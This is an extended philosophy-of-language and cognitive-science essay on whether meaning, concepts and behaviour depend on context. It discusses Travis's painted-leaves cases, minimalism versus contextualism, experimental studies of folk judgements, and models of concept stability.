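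Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that, for a large class of cases, the meaning of a word is its use in the language. In one example, a builder calls out "Slab!" and his assistant brings one. The word is an order there because of what the two men do with it, which nobody could learn by looking at a slab. Recanati takes from James Conant the idea that contextualism extends, in Wittgenstein's spirit, Frege's principle that a word has meaning only in a sentence. It adds that a sentence has a definite content only when somebody says something with it. But a use "in the language" is an established practice that covers many occasions, so even if use gives words their meaning, that practice might still fix a single set of truth conditions for "the leaves are green". Contextualists therefore need cases in which established use doesn't settle a sentence's truth conditions.

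### The cat in outer space

In *Literal meaning* (1978), John Searle attacks the view that the literal meaning of a sentence is the meaning it has outside every context. Everyone makes exceptions for words such as "I", so he uses "The cat is on the mat" and supposes that we already know which cat, which mat and what time the speaker has in mind. If the cat and the mat are touching in outer space, far from any source of gravity, it is unclear whether the cat is on the mat. There is no up or down, so we might as well say that the mat is on the cat. The same question arises on Earth if the cat hangs from invisible wires and touches the mat without putting any weight on it.

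The sentence "the cat is on the mat" can be useful even without gravity. Suppose astronauts see pairs of cats and mats float past the window, some with the cat uppermost from where they sit and some with the mat uppermost. If one of them says "the cat is on the mat", the others will know which sort she means. So we can't save the theory that literal meaning is independent of context by making gravity part of the meaning of "on", because the astronauts use the word literally without it. Searle also thinks that a literal sentence depends on indefinitely many assumptions, and that any statement of them would rely on further ones.

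Searle later developed the point with the verb "cut". If we ask someone to cut the grass and he slices it with a knife, or ask him to cut the cake and he runs a lawnmower over it, he hasn't done what we asked, though "cut" isn't ambiguous in the way that "bank" is. Searle holds that we are guided by the Background, his name for the abilities, habits and unstated assumptions that we bring to everything we say. Much of it is know-how, such as knowing how to eat a cake, which we couldn't add to the sentence as a further clause. He accepts that sentences have literal meanings, but claims that a literal meaning yields truth conditions only against a Background.

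A defender of fixed meanings could reply that "on" has one meaning, which doesn't settle whether the word applies in some strange situations, such as the floating cat's. The meaning of "bald" likewise doesn't settle whether some people are bald. This reply is harder to defend for Searle's astronauts, who can tell whether the cat is on the mat, but their version of the story also adds a point of view that the first version lacked. A case in which everything about the objects stayed the same but the verdicts were opposite would be stronger evidence against fixed meanings.

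### Pia's leaves

Charles Travis has constructed many such cases. In the best known, as Vicente recounts it in *On Travis cases* (2012), a woman called Pia has some red leaves that someone has painted green. A photographer needs green leaves for a picture. Pia says "The leaves are green", and she seems to be right. When a botanist then comes looking for green leaves, Pia says the same words about the same leaves, but this time she seems to be wrong.

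In another example, ink can look blue in the bottle but not write blue, or the reverse, and whether "the ink is blue" is true depends on which matters. In a third, Hugo says "The walls are beige" of white plaster walls painted beige. Hansen explains in *Just What Is It That Makes Travis's Examples So Different, So Appealing?* that Hugo speaks truly if he and Odile are choosing a rug, but falsely if the building's superintendent is looking for walls made of beige plaster, which gives off poison gas.

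We can set out the argument from the leaves as follows:

1. "The leaves are green" has the same meaning on both occasions.
2. Nothing in the sentence takes a different value from the context, as "I" does when the speaker changes.
3. The leaves are the same on both occasions.
4. What Pia says is true to the photographer and false to the botanist.

The meaning of the sentence does not fix its truth conditions, because if it did, the same leaves would meet them both times or neither time.

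The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Travis among those who deny that words have conventional meanings, but Vicente and Hansen both read him differently. The argument depends on their reading, since it assumes that the meaning stays the same. On this reading, a word's standing meaning limits what people can use it to say. What they do say with it also depends on how a "reasonable judge" would understand the words, given what the speakers are doing. Who counts as a reasonable judge can vary with the subject. Anglers and ichthyologists are reasonable judges of talk about dace, a kind of fish, but most of us are not. Travis thinks no finite set of contextual factors could replace the judge.

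### Variables that nobody pronounces

The philosopher Jason Stanley thinks that such sentences contain unpronounced variables that take their values from the context. Borg and Fisher (2021), in *Semantic content and utterance context*, explain his argument with the sentence "In each decade of the twentieth century, old typewriters were used." On one natural reading, the typewriters were old for the decade in which they were used, so the standard of age changes from decade to decade within a single utterance. Stanley infers that the sentence contains a hidden variable for the comparison class, and that "each decade" controls it, much as "every boy" controls "his" in "Every boy loves his mother". If so, the variable is presumably also in the plainer sentence "I had an old typewriter", where the conversation supplies its value.

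For the leaves, this might mean that "green" comes with a variable for the part of the thing that has to be green, as Zoltán Szabó has proposed. The photographer's interest sets this variable to the outer surface, and the botanist's sets it to whatever is under the paint. The view has the advantage that context affects what is said in an orderly way, and linguists have independent reasons to believe in unpronounced elements.

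The argument from "each decade" seems to apply too widely, though. People can say "Everywhere I go, two plus two is four", and we would not want to conclude that "two plus two is four" contains a hidden element for place. Vicente objects that the view would need hidden elements nearly everywhere, including in "new book", which can mean a new copy or a new text, and in verbs such as "break".

A variable for the relevant part does not help with the ink, because the line it leaves on paper isn't part of it. We could add another variable for that, and more for other cases. Or we could have one variable for "the way in which the thing has to be green", which would cover every case. But then the context's whole role would be to set the value, and the theory wouldn't explain how it does so. Vicente makes a similar complaint about Daniel Rothschild and Gabriel Segal, who treat predicates such as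 "green" as context-sensitive, like "I", but leave open which factors set their content.

### One meaning and many speech acts

Minimalists accept that the meaning of the sentence stays the same and that it has no hidden variables, but deny that its truth value changes. The best-known are Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore, who wrote *Insensitive Semantics* (2005) together, and Emma Borg. They hold that "the leaves are green" is true if and only if the leaves in question are green, whoever is asking. Only a few expressions, such as "I", "that" and the tenses, take values from the context. But speakers can do many things with one sentence, and the context affects all of these. When Pia answers the botanist, she also implies that her leaves will do for his research, which is false. This is what Paul Grice called an implicature, something a speaker gets across without saying it.

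Borg, a minimalist, thinks that deciding whether the painted leaves really are green isn't the job of a theory of meaning. According to Vicente, she holds that people confuse knowing a sentence's truth conditions with knowing when those conditions are met. A competent speaker may know what it takes for "the leaves are green" to be true without being able to classify painted leaves.

But the painted leaves are either green or not, so minimalists must say that Pia told both people the truth or told both a falsehood. Suppose she told both the truth. Then the botanist, on seeing the paint, should complain only that she misled him. Yet it would be natural for him to say "But these aren't green", and he seems to be right. Minimalists must count this remark as literally false.

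Critics also doubt that minimal contents are complete. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Anna is ready", which no one can judge true or false without knowing what Anna is ready for. Minimalists can reply that it means she is ready for something or other, but then the sentence is nearly always true. Cappelen and Lepore insist that the content is complete as it stands.

The other main objection to minimal contents is that nobody needs them. Borg and Fisher take an example from a speech in which J. K. Rowling recalls a bad time in her life and says "I still had a daughter whom I adored." The minimal content would be true even if the daughter were someone else's child whom she had kidnapped. Rowling did not mean something that weak, and no one in the audience thought she did. In reply, Borg argues that competent speakers can always work out the minimal content, even if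 they often don't bother, and that we hold one another strictly liable for it. Cappelen and Lepore say that people fall back on it when communication goes wrong. This is plausible for some disputes. A man who says "I haven't had a drink", meaning that evening, can't object much if someone holds him to the literal meaning of his words.

### Rich nouns

Vicente accepts that the truth value changes and finds no hidden variable in the sentence, but he denies that its meaning stays the same. He thinks the difference lies in "leaves" and that "green" means the same both times, though others have suggested that "green" is ambiguous.

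He starts from the linguist James Pustejovsky's idea that our entry for a noun in the mental dictionary holds a great deal of information. We think of the opening when someone crawls through a window, of the glass when the window is broken, and of the frame when it is rotten. Similarly, our entry for "leaf" includes the information that leaves are physical objects, and that physical objects can have an original surface under the one we see. So "green" can apply to leaves in at least two ways. The meanings of the words supply both, and the context only helps us select one. Meaning therefore does determine truth conditions, but only after this selection.

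Vicente's account explains why the noun matters to what counts as green, but he acknowledges the difficulty of keeping knowledge of language apart from knowledge of the world. He mentions a variant in which Pia paints dead autumn leaves and the botanist may want fresh ones, so the entry for "leaf" also has to include the fact that leaves are living things that are typically green while alive. If we may add any fact about leaves when a new case requires it, the theory can accommodate every case but predicts very little.

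Semantic relativists accept all four premises and the conclusion, but find the conclusion unexciting. Stefano Predelli, for instance, says that formal semantics already evaluates sentences relative to circumstances, such as a possible world and a time, and can add whatever distinguishes the photographer's case from the botanist's. This may well describe the cases tidily, but it leaves us with the same question about which features to add.

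### Filling a slot and adjusting a meaning

Contextualists answer those who posit hidden variables by distinguishing two effects of context, which Recanati calls saturation and modulation. In saturation, context fills a slot that the words themselves provide. "John's car" means the car that has some relation to John, and until we know whether he owns it, has rented it or is painting it, the phrase refers to nothing in particular. In modulation, context adjusts a meaning that was already complete. "There is a lion in the courtyard" makes sense as a claim about an animal, but in front of a palace we may take it to be about a statue. We do this to make sense of the speaker, not because any word in the sentence requires it.

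Recanati's other examples of modulation include "I am parked out back", where the speaker attributes to herself a property she has because of her car, and "The ham sandwich left without paying", where a waiter means the customer who ordered it. "She took out her key and opened the door" suggests that she took out the key first and used it to open the door, though the words state neither. Modulation is closely related to what psychologists call ad hoc concepts, which people construct for the purpose at hand. If Recanati is right, hidden variables are the wrong model for many cases, because a variable always needs a value, while modulation is optional.

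Contextualists argue, against the minimalists, that we can do without minimal contents. Recanati argues that a hearer can adjust the meaning of a word before combining it with others, whereas many people suppose that the hearer combines the literal meanings first and then adjusts the result. His example is "There is a stone lion in the courtyard". If the adjustment came last, we would first arrive at a lion made of stone, and then at a representation of such a lion. But we understand the sentence to be about a stone representation of a lion. So "lion" must already mean a statue when we combine it with "stone", and the literal content of the whole sentence plays no part in how we understand it.

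This is a strong objection to the view that hearers must grasp the minimal content before they can reach the intended one. It has less force against Borg, who says only that they could do so. She then has to explain why this capacity matters if we so seldom use it. She argues that it underlies successful communication and helps to explain how children develop.

Contextualists also face problems. Suppose that "I had an old typewriter" means, in its context, that the typewriter was old by the standards of the 1990s. Borg and Fisher point out that we can then imagine two further contexts, one where the standards of the early 1990s matter and one where those of the late 1990s do, and so on. Contextualists could answer that what a speaker says has to rule out only the possibilities that matter in the conversation, but it is hard to say exactly which these are. It is also hard to draw a principled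 line between an adjusted meaning and an implicature. Without one, a minimalist can always claim that Pia only implicated what the contextualist calls the content of her statement.

### What ordinary speakers say

All these arguments depend on Travis being right about what we would say, and Hansen gives a reason for caution. J. L. Austin described an official who, hurrying to quell a riot, drives over a child's go-cart rather than stop to move it. Austin said the official did this intentionally but not deliberately, and many philosophers have agreed. Hansen and Emmanuel Chemla gave people the story with Austin's comment, with a comment that reversed his verdict, or with no comment. Reversing the comment reversed people's judgements, and people who saw no comment did not side with Austin. Travis also tells his readers what to think about his examples, so their agreement may partly reflect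 his prompting.

Hansen and Chemla also tested examples in Travis's style in 2013. According to Ziółkowski's *Experimenting on Contextualism* (2017), 39 people judged ten pairs of stories, each pair placing the same sentence in two contexts. Four pairs concerned colour words, four concerned the verb "know", and two were miscellaneous. Each participant saw every context once with the sentence and once with its negation, and made 44 judgements in all, including those for a control story. For most of the colour and miscellaneous stories, people on average accepted the sentence in one context and rejected it in the other. For "know", the context made little or no difference. The results for the negated sentences were the reverse of those for the positive ones. This supports the contextualist view of the botanist's "But these aren't green", since people accepted such denials more readily in the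 contexts where Travis would expect them to.

Thirty-nine people is a small sample, and some of them may have guessed the experimenters' aim by the fortieth story. In *The Context-Sensitivity of Color Adjectives and Folk Intuitions*, Ziółkowski (2021) therefore repeated the colour stories with 1,128 people, each of whom saw only one pair. In his version of the leaves story, a friend asks Pia for green leaves either for a stage set or for a study of green-leaf chemistry. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that Pia's claim was true. In the first experiment, 732 people saw the two contexts one after the other, half in each order, so their first answers could also be compared between separate groups. In the second, 396 people saw the contexts side by side.

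Ziółkowski and Zyglewicz later used the leaves to test Vicente's theory in *Truth-conditional variability of color ascriptions*. If the noun causes the shift, the shift should disappear when Pia says "These are green" without the noun. They registered this prediction in advance and randomly assigned 431 people to one of two contexts and one of two sentences. The table gives the average ratings from both papers. The last column is the difference between the averages divided by the spread of the answers. By convention, about 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

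| Study and design | Stage set | Chemistry study | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziółkowski, separate groups | 3.62 | 2.65 | 0.62 |
| Ziółkowski, one after the other | 3.53 | 2.55 | 0.60 |
| Ziółkowski, side by side | 3.87 | 2.46 | 0.79 |
| Ziółkowski and Zyglewicz, "These leaves are green" | 3.63 | 2.52 | 0.84 |
| Ziółkowski and Zyglewicz, "These are green" | 3.78 | 2.36 | 1.15 |

Context clearly affects what people say about the leaves, whichever way one runs the experiment, but people given the same context still disagree a good deal. When Ziółkowski and Zyglewicz asked 178 other people whether "These are green" was true or false in the chemistry story, 42 per cent said that it was true. Some of them may have been using "green" in a technical sense. The russet leaves of a Japanese maple contain chlorophyll, as Ziółkowski notes, so in that sense they were green even before Pia painted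 them.

His other stories gave weaker results. People agreed slightly less that painted walls were brown when the context concerned what was under the paint, but their average rating stayed above 4. A story about a kettle produced a shift only when separate groups saw the two contexts, and one about apples produced none in the expected direction. When he pooled the four stories, 61 per cent of those who saw the contexts one after the other gave both the same rating, and only 14 per cent went from agreeing to disagreeing. The share who switched was presumably higher for the leaves, but it is still hard to maintain that every competent speaker would react as Travis does.

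Removing the noun made no difference either, which counts against Vicente unless readers mentally supplied "leaves". To check this, Ziółkowski and Zyglewicz showed people the chemistry story with "These are green" and later asked whether it had contained "These leaves are green". In the first version of the test, 81 per cent of 182 people wrongly said yes. In a second, easier version, 24 per cent chose the wrong sentence. If Vicente were right, the mistake should have been more common among people who had judged Pia's claim false. It was, but only by 26 per cent to 21, which could easily be chance. I would not put much weight on this test, because the story mentions leaves several times, and a reader can think of the things in the basket as leaves while remembering Pia's exact words.

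The experiments don't decide between the other theories. Contextualists and believers in hidden variables both expect the shift, and minimalists can say that people who rate Pia's claim are rating what she conveyed.

### How people understand one another

Even if what a sentence says changes with the occasion, people can understand each other, partly because the changes have limits. Nobody can use "the leaves are green" to say that the leaves are heavy, and someone who points at a cow and calls it a horse has usually made a mistake. Standing meaning leaves the hearer with a fairly small range of things the speaker could sensibly be saying.

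The hearer can then use what both parties know about the purpose of the conversation. In all these stories the friend tells Pia what the leaves are for before she answers. Suppose instead that the botanist asks only whether she has any green leaves. She says yes, he drives over, and he finds the paint. The two will probably sort it out quickly with a few more words ("I meant naturally green"). People need to agree only on the differences that matter to what they are doing, not on everything that would count as green, and when they turn out to disagree, they can usually clear up the misunderstanding.

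The minimal content that Cappelen and Lepore recommend as a fallback would not help here. Pia can insist that the leaves are green, the botanist can insist that they are not, and both can claim to be speaking literally.

The theories also differ over whether anyone could list the factors that affect meaning. Stanley's approach implies a list of slots, and for Vicente the possible meanings exist before anyone speaks and context only picks one. But the chlorophyll in the maple leaves provides a sense of "green leaves" that depends on neither the paint nor the colour beneath it, and people had to discover chlorophyll before they could use that sense. If the entry for "leaf" can include whatever people find out about leaves, new discoveries could make any list out of date.

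Not every sentence is like this. Hansen agrees with Szabó that no story could make "The number is even" false of the number four, and Travis himself allows that mathematical words may be exceptions. For "green", one could list a single factor, the purpose of the conversation. But dependence is listable only if there is also a rule that leads from the listed factors to the value, and no one has stated a rule that leads from people's purposes to what counts as green. For now, the best way to find out whether the leaves count as green is to ask a sensible speaker who knows what they are for.

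## Whether concepts stay the same across contexts

A sensible speaker decides whether Pia's painted leaves count as green using what she knows about leaves, most of which she knew before anyone asked. Psychologists would say that she has a concept of a leaf, by which they usually mean the body of information a person uses by default in sorting and reasoning about a kind of thing. The philosopher Edouard Machery spelled out this usage in *Doing without Concepts* (2009), where "by default" means that the information comes to mind immediately and in any context.

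Not everyone thinks that people have concepts in this sense. Some psychologists and philosophers hold that people retrieve a stable core from memory whenever they think about leaves, and that context only adds to it. Others hold that people put a concept together afresh each time, from whatever the occasion brings to mind. Both sides agree that people keep a great deal of knowledge about leaves from one day to the next, but they disagree about whether some part of it always comes to mind first. Gershenson's "cat" example could not settle this, because he was describing how people use the word, and the dispute is about what they retrieve from memory.

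### Cups, bowls and basketballs

In 1973 the linguist William Labov published experiments in which people named line drawings of vessels. The vessels ranged from as wide as they were deep to two and a half times as wide. People called the narrow ones cups, and more people said "bowl" as the vessels got wider, with no sharp boundary. Labov then asked people to imagine the same vessels holding coffee, mashed potatoes or cut flowers. With mashed potatoes, people started saying "bowl" at narrower widths than when he didn't mention any contents.

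A concept that never changes could still lead people to give the same drawing different names, if it covers use as well as shape. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone's stored rule is to divide the width by the depth, add 0.5 if the vessel holds food, and say "bowl" if the total is at least 2. A vessel 1.9 times as wide as it is deep then scores 1.9 when empty, which makes it a cup, and 2.4 when full of potatoes, which makes it a bowl. The rule is as constant as Kaplan's rule for "I". Another explanation starts from Hampton, Dubois and Yeh's assumption that people put a thing in a category if it is similar enough to their idea of a typical member. The similarity required may vary between occasions, and so may the concept that people retrieve. The potatoes might therefore only have lowered the standard for calling something a bowl.

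In a 1982 paper, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou distinguished properties that a word brings to mind in every context from those it brings to mind only in some. People who think of a basketball think of it as round, but it hardly occurs to them that it floats unless, say, someone needs a life preserver. In his main experiment, people read a sentence and then judged, as fast as they could, whether the thing it mentioned had a certain property. They took about the same time to confirm that a skunk smells whether or not the sentence had hinted at the smell. But they were quicker to confirm that a roof can be walked on after reading about a roof that creaked under a repairman than after reading a sentence that had nothing to do with walking on it.

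Speed of response is better evidence than naming, because everyone in the experiment already knew that people can walk on roofs, and the sentence changed only how quickly they could use that knowledge. Barsalou concluded that concepts have a core plus other information that depends on context, but five years later he had given up the idea of a core.

### How far people agree with themselves

Barsalou changed his mind partly because of research on typicality, which is how good an example of a category something is. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch had asked people to rate examples on a seven-point scale. They agreed, for instance, that a dog is a better example of an animal than a platypus is. When she split the raters into two halves, the halves' average ratings correlated above 0.90, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Many psychologists took this to mean that people share a stored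 prototype, a summary of the features that members of a category tend to have.

Barsalou objected that averages hide individual differences, and Scott (2003) accepts the statistical point in *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability*. If two people's ratings typically correlate at *r*, the averages of two groups of *n* people correlate at about *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). With *r* = 0.30 and 100 people in each group, that comes to 0.98, so groups can agree almost perfectly even when individuals agree only weakly. Barsalou instead compared every possible pair of raters, and in 20 groups the average correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.60. When people rated the same items twice, up to a month apart, their two sets of ratings correlated at about 0.80.

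Barsalou also cited evidence that context changes which members of a category people find typical. Emilie Roth and Edward Shoben showed people a sentence about two secretaries gossiping over a beverage on their morning break, then asked how well various drinks fitted their idea of the beverage. Coffee and tea scored much higher than they did without the sentence. When Barsalou asked American students to judge birds from different points of view, they rated robins and sparrows as typical from an American standpoint, but swans and peacocks as typical from a Chinese one. He concluded that stable concepts are an "analytic fiction" and that people build concepts when they need them, using part of what they know.

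### All concepts made on the spot, or some by default

People can clearly make up a concept when they need one. Barsalou studied what he called ad hoc categories, such as things to save from a burning house. Children, jewellery and photo albums have little in common, yet people readily agree that they are good examples of this category and that chairs are not.

Casasanto and Lupyan (2011), in *Ad hoc cognition*, extend the idea to every concept, including those behind ordinary words such as "dog". Noting how flexibly people use words, they suggest that the stability of concepts may be an illusion. On their view, the concept a person constructs depends on how the cues of the moment interact with the physical, social and linguistic context. These are never quite the same twice, so no concept is either. According to Hernández-Conde's *Articulating Context-Dependence*, they explain the apparent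 stability by what the concepts built on different occasions have in common, and deny that anything invariant lies behind them.

The weak step in Casasanto and Lupyan's argument is from "never quite the same" to "nothing invariant". People never sign their names exactly the same way twice, but they have learned something that makes the signatures alike. Casasanto and Lupyan need to explain what makes one person's successive ideas of a dog alike. If the answer is that she draws on the same memories each time, they have conceded that something important stays the same. Hernández-Conde thinks the main weakness of their proposal is that they have not worked it into a theory of how concepts are structured. Researchers still find the proposal useful. *Ad hoc concepts and linguistic relativity* (Athanasopoulos, Flecken and Vanek, 2026) uses it to reinterpret experiments on whether the language people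 speak affects how they think.

Machery defends stable defaults. He separates default knowledge, which comes to mind in every context, from background knowledge about the same kind of thing, which comes to mind only when a context calls for it. On this view the smell of a skunk belongs to the default and the strength of a roof to the background, so Barsalou's 1982 results are just what one would expect. Machery can also accept nearly all the evidence for flexibility, since it may only show that contexts bring in background knowledge. (He doubts the usefulness of the word "concept" for a different reason. He thinks that the default knowledge about one category comes in several quite different kinds, such as prototypes, memories of particular examples, and theories about causes.)

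This defence works only if there is enough default knowledge to explain how people sort or reason. *Concepts as Pluralistic Hybrids* objects that no default bodies of knowledge serve most of our higher thinking, because which information we use is highly sensitive to context. Someone who cooks salmon on Friday and fishes for salmon on Saturday may use almost none of the same information on the two days. Machery could reply that a few facts come to mind both times, such as that a salmon is a fish. But if those facts are too few to explain how the person sorts or reasons, then default knowledge exists but is not a concept by his definition.

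### What variation in performance shows

Most of the evidence against stable concepts is that people give different answers on different occasions, so the argument depends on whether this variation reflects a change in what they have stored. The correlation of 0.80 between sessions does not show such a change, because random slips alone could produce it. Suppose that each person has a fixed typicality value for each item, and that each rating equals this value plus a random slip. If the fixed values have variance *V* and the slips have variance *W*, the correlation between two sessions is *V* / (*V* + *W*). This equals 0.80 when *W* is a quarter of *V*, so the slips are typically half as large as the differences between items. On a seven-point scale, someone who wavers between 3 and 5 for a middling example would produce about that much noise.

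The details fit this explanation fairly well. Barsalou found that people were consistent about very typical and very untypical items and less consistent about those in between, where, as Scott points out, the scale leaves ratings the most room to vary. People also varied less when they ranked items than when they rated them. Scott compares these results with studies by Francis Bellezza, in which people listed examples or properties of things twice, a week apart. The overlap between a person's two lists was 0.69 for examples and only about 0.50 for properties. People are more consistent when they judge items given to them than when they list their own, as they should be if the judgement draws on something fixed. But the inconsistencies could also come from differences in what people retrieve, and correlations of this kind cannot separate the two sources.

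Effects of context are harder to dismiss as noise, because everyone shifts in the same direction. Scott replies that the participants were rating against a different concept. Someone who reads about the secretaries thinks of a beverage that secretaries drink in the morning, and coffee is a good example of that, while the concept of a beverage stays the same. This familiar move of putting the context into the description is reasonable here, because people work out what secretaries drink in the morning from what they already know about drinks, offices and mornings, and none of that knowledge has to change. But if people always think about drinks in one situation or another, the concepts that guide them may nearly always be made up for the occasion, and they may seldom use the plain concept of a beverage on its own.

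Scott also tested whether the list of items on the page is itself a context that shapes typicality ratings. One group of 32 students rated animals, fish, monsters and superheroes in booklets with one category per page. Another 31 saw items from ten categories one at a time, in random order, on a computer. The two groups' average ratings correlated between 0.90 and 0.95 for the four categories they shared. For the six other categories, the computer group's averages correlated between 0.81 and 0.97 with those Rosch had collected almost thirty years earlier.

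So the surrounding items make little difference to average ratings. Scott concludes that people retrieve an invariant concept, but stable performance is no better evidence of what people store than unstable performance. Someone who worked out each time how good an example a trout is, using the same large stock of knowledge, would also give much the same answer in a booklet and on a screen. Scott also did not vary the purpose of the task, which is what mattered in the stories about Pia's leaves.

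Measures of retrieval, such as Barsalou's response times, come closest to answering the question. They suggest that some information comes to mind with the word in any ordinary context, as Machery says. Casasanto and Lupyan could reply that a bare word on a laboratory screen is a context too, and that in some other contexts the smell of a skunk might come to mind slowly. They may be right, but they would need to find such contexts. Even if they did, people could still have a default that usually comes to mind, and the evidence on either side probably won't support more than that.

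### A concept that changes state

*Contextualizing Concepts Using a Mathematical Generalization of the Quantum Formalism* (Gabora and Aerts, 2002) presents a model in which a concept persists but is in different states in different contexts. The idea comes from physics, where measuring a particle can change its state, and context plays the role of the measurement. Gabora and Aerts borrow only the mathematics, so the model doesn't require the brain to be a quantum device.

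The model has three sets (states, contexts and properties) and two functions. The function μ(*q*, *e*, *p*) gives the probability that context *e* turns state *p* into state *q*. The function ν(*p*, *a*) gives the weight, between 0 and 1, of property *a* when the concept is in state *p*. A concept that no particular context has affected is in its ground state. In this model, a context leaves the concept in a new state, which the next context then acts on, whereas in the notation *f*(*x*, *c*) = *v* the item *x* stays the same and the context only yields a value.

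In *A Theory of Concepts and Their Combinations I*, Aerts and Gabora emailed a questionnaire about the concept "pet" to 81 friends and colleagues. It listed 14 animals, 14 properties and seven situations, including one in which "the pet is just a pet". For each situation, people rated from 0 to 7 how often each animal would appear and how well each property would apply to the pet. Aerts and Gabora converted the animal ratings into shares and divided the property ratings by 7 to get weights. The table gives some of the results.

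| | Just a pet | Chewing a bone | Being taught to talk | Explains why its owner is weird | Is a fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share: dog | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Share: parrot | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Share: spider | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Share: goldfish | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Share: guppy | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Weight: furry | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
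| Weight: feathered | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Weight: likes to sit on its owner's lap | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Weight: lives in and around the house | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The column for "just a pet" describes the ground state, and each other column describes the state that a context produces. Aerts and Gabora say that a concept's most characteristic properties barely change when it combines with another concept, and give living in a house as an example. Their figures only partly support this. When the pet is a fish, the weight of living in a house falls much less than the weights of the other properties, but it still falls from 0.94 to 0.58.

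A list of features with fixed weights, by contrast, ranks items the same way in every context. In a standard prototype theory, an item's distance from the concept is the square root of Σ (*x* − *p*)², where *x* is the item's value for a feature, *p* is the feature's weight in the prototype, and the sum runs over all the features. The smaller the distance, the more typical the item. Suppose the only features are fur, feathers and sitting on laps, and a dog scores 1, 0, 1 and a parrot 0, 1, 0. With the ground-state weights, the dog is 0.71 from "pet" and the parrot 1.11, so the dog is the more typical pet. With the weights for a pet that is being taught to talk, the dog's distance is 1.36 and the parrot's 0.38, so the parrot is more typical. *Concepts and Their Dynamics* (2012), a later paper on the model, accordingly presents the model as a generalization of prototype theory, in which each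 new state is a "contextualized prototype".

The model also fits the guppy effect, which was a problem for earlier theories. People rate a guppy as a poor example of a pet and a poor example of a fish, but as a good example of a pet fish. One early proposal was that an item's typicality in a combined concept is the lower of its typicalities in the two parts. By this rule, a guppy that scores 0.3 as a pet and 0.4 as a fish should score 0.3 as a pet fish, but people rate it much higher. Gabora and Aerts mention that a weighted version of the rule does fairly well. They explain the effect by treating each concept in "pet fish" as a context for the other, so that "pet" is no longer in the state in which guppies were poor examples.

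Combinations can also have properties that neither part has. People think that pet birds live in cages and talk, but they don't think this of pets or birds in general. Merging a list of properties for "pet" with a list for "bird" would therefore not produce these properties. Statistical tests are needed to determine whether combined concepts are like quantum systems in a stricter sense.

These results favour the model over a fixed list of features, but not over a fixed memory of examples. In the ground state, goldfish make up 0.10 of pets and guppies 0.09, and these are the only fish on the questionnaire. Someone who kept these proportions in memory unchanged and ignored every pet that isn't a fish would give goldfish 0.10/0.19 = 0.53 and guppies 0.09/0.19 = 0.47. The participants gave 0.48 and 0.46. Similarly, people who remember pet birds can remember that they lived in cages. The questionnaire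 asked which animals turn up in which situations, so the answers may show only that people know a lot about animals. The guppy was not a poor example of a pet on this measure, since only dogs, cats and goldfish had higher ratings in the ground state.

If the order of contexts mattered, that would be better evidence that a concept's state changes. In the model, each context acts on the state left by the previous one, so the same two contexts can have different effects in different orders. Ignoring the irrelevant examples could not produce this difference. The questionnaire did not test for it, because it always applied a single context to the ground state.

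The model also doesn't settle Machery's disagreement with Casasanto and Lupyan, because either side could adopt its mathematics. A ground state that people can report when asked about pets in general looks much like a default. But Gabora and Aerts hold that a concept always needs some context to take a definite form, and that without one it can be described only as a combination of all the forms it might take.

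The model also doesn't explain how people deal with a context for the first time. Aerts and Gabora collect the contexts that they think relevant and find the values of μ and ν by experiment. They can combine contexts already on their list, such as running through the garden and trying to catch a cat, but they have to add a new context before the model can cover it. If the pet is travelling by plane, they would need to send out another questionnaire, though the people filling it in could say at once that the pet is more likely to be a cat than a goldfish.

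## What it means for behaviour to depend on context

Psychologists learn about someone's concept of a pet from what the person does, even if that is only filling in a questionnaire. Behaviour is easier to observe than concepts, but the claim that it depends on context is no clearer than the same claim about concepts. The claim about behaviour can mean that agents do different things in different situations, that the situation helps determine which action a movement is, or that the right description of behaviour depends on who is describing it.

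### Movements, actions and descriptions

Nobody disputes that behaviour varies with the situation. A man may shout at football matches and keep quiet in libraries. This doesn't show that he has changed, any more than sugar changes its nature because it dissolves in water and not in oil. Even a simple machine, such as Barbara Webb's cricket robot, behaves differently in different surroundings with the same circuit. Such variation raises the empirical question of how much behaviour varies, and with what, but it doesn't support any philosophical thesis on its own.

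The claim that actions depend on context is more interesting. In an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, which the anthropologist Clifford Geertz made famous, two boys each close one eye. One has a twitch and the other is winking at a friend, but their eyelids move in the same way, so an action is more than a movement. The example doesn't yet show that the surroundings make the difference, though, because only one boy intends to signal, and an intention is a fact about the boy.

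To test whether behaviour depends on context, we have to keep the agent's mind the same as well as the body. Suppose two people on different committees raise their hands, both intending to vote, but one chair has just closed the vote too quietly for the member to hear. That member has only tried to vote, while the other has voted. This is constitutive dependence, and it supports the thesis that everything about an agent's body and mind may still leave open what the agent has done. The thesis holds only for some descriptions of behaviour, since both members have raised their hands whatever the chair did.

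Descriptions also depend on observers. A park keeper who sees a woman feeding pigeons may report a breach of the by-laws, while a passer-by reports an act of kindness. Both can be right, and whether she broke the by-laws doesn't depend on who is asking. Similarly, in Gershenson and Heylighen's example of entropy, the observer chooses how to group the states but not the resulting entropy. We would have a reason to be relativists about behaviour only if observers gave conflicting answers to the same question and nothing could settle which was right.

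### Pepper's contextualism and its descendant in psychology

In *World Hypotheses* (1942), the philosopher Stephen Pepper argued that each large system of metaphysics grows out of a root metaphor, a familiar thing that its supporters take as a pattern for the whole world. Mechanism's root metaphor is the machine, while contextualism, his name for the pragmatism of Charles Sanders Peirce, William James and John Dewey, starts from an ongoing act in its setting. Pepper examined six systems and thought that four of them, including mechanism and contextualism, came closest to explaining everything with few concepts.

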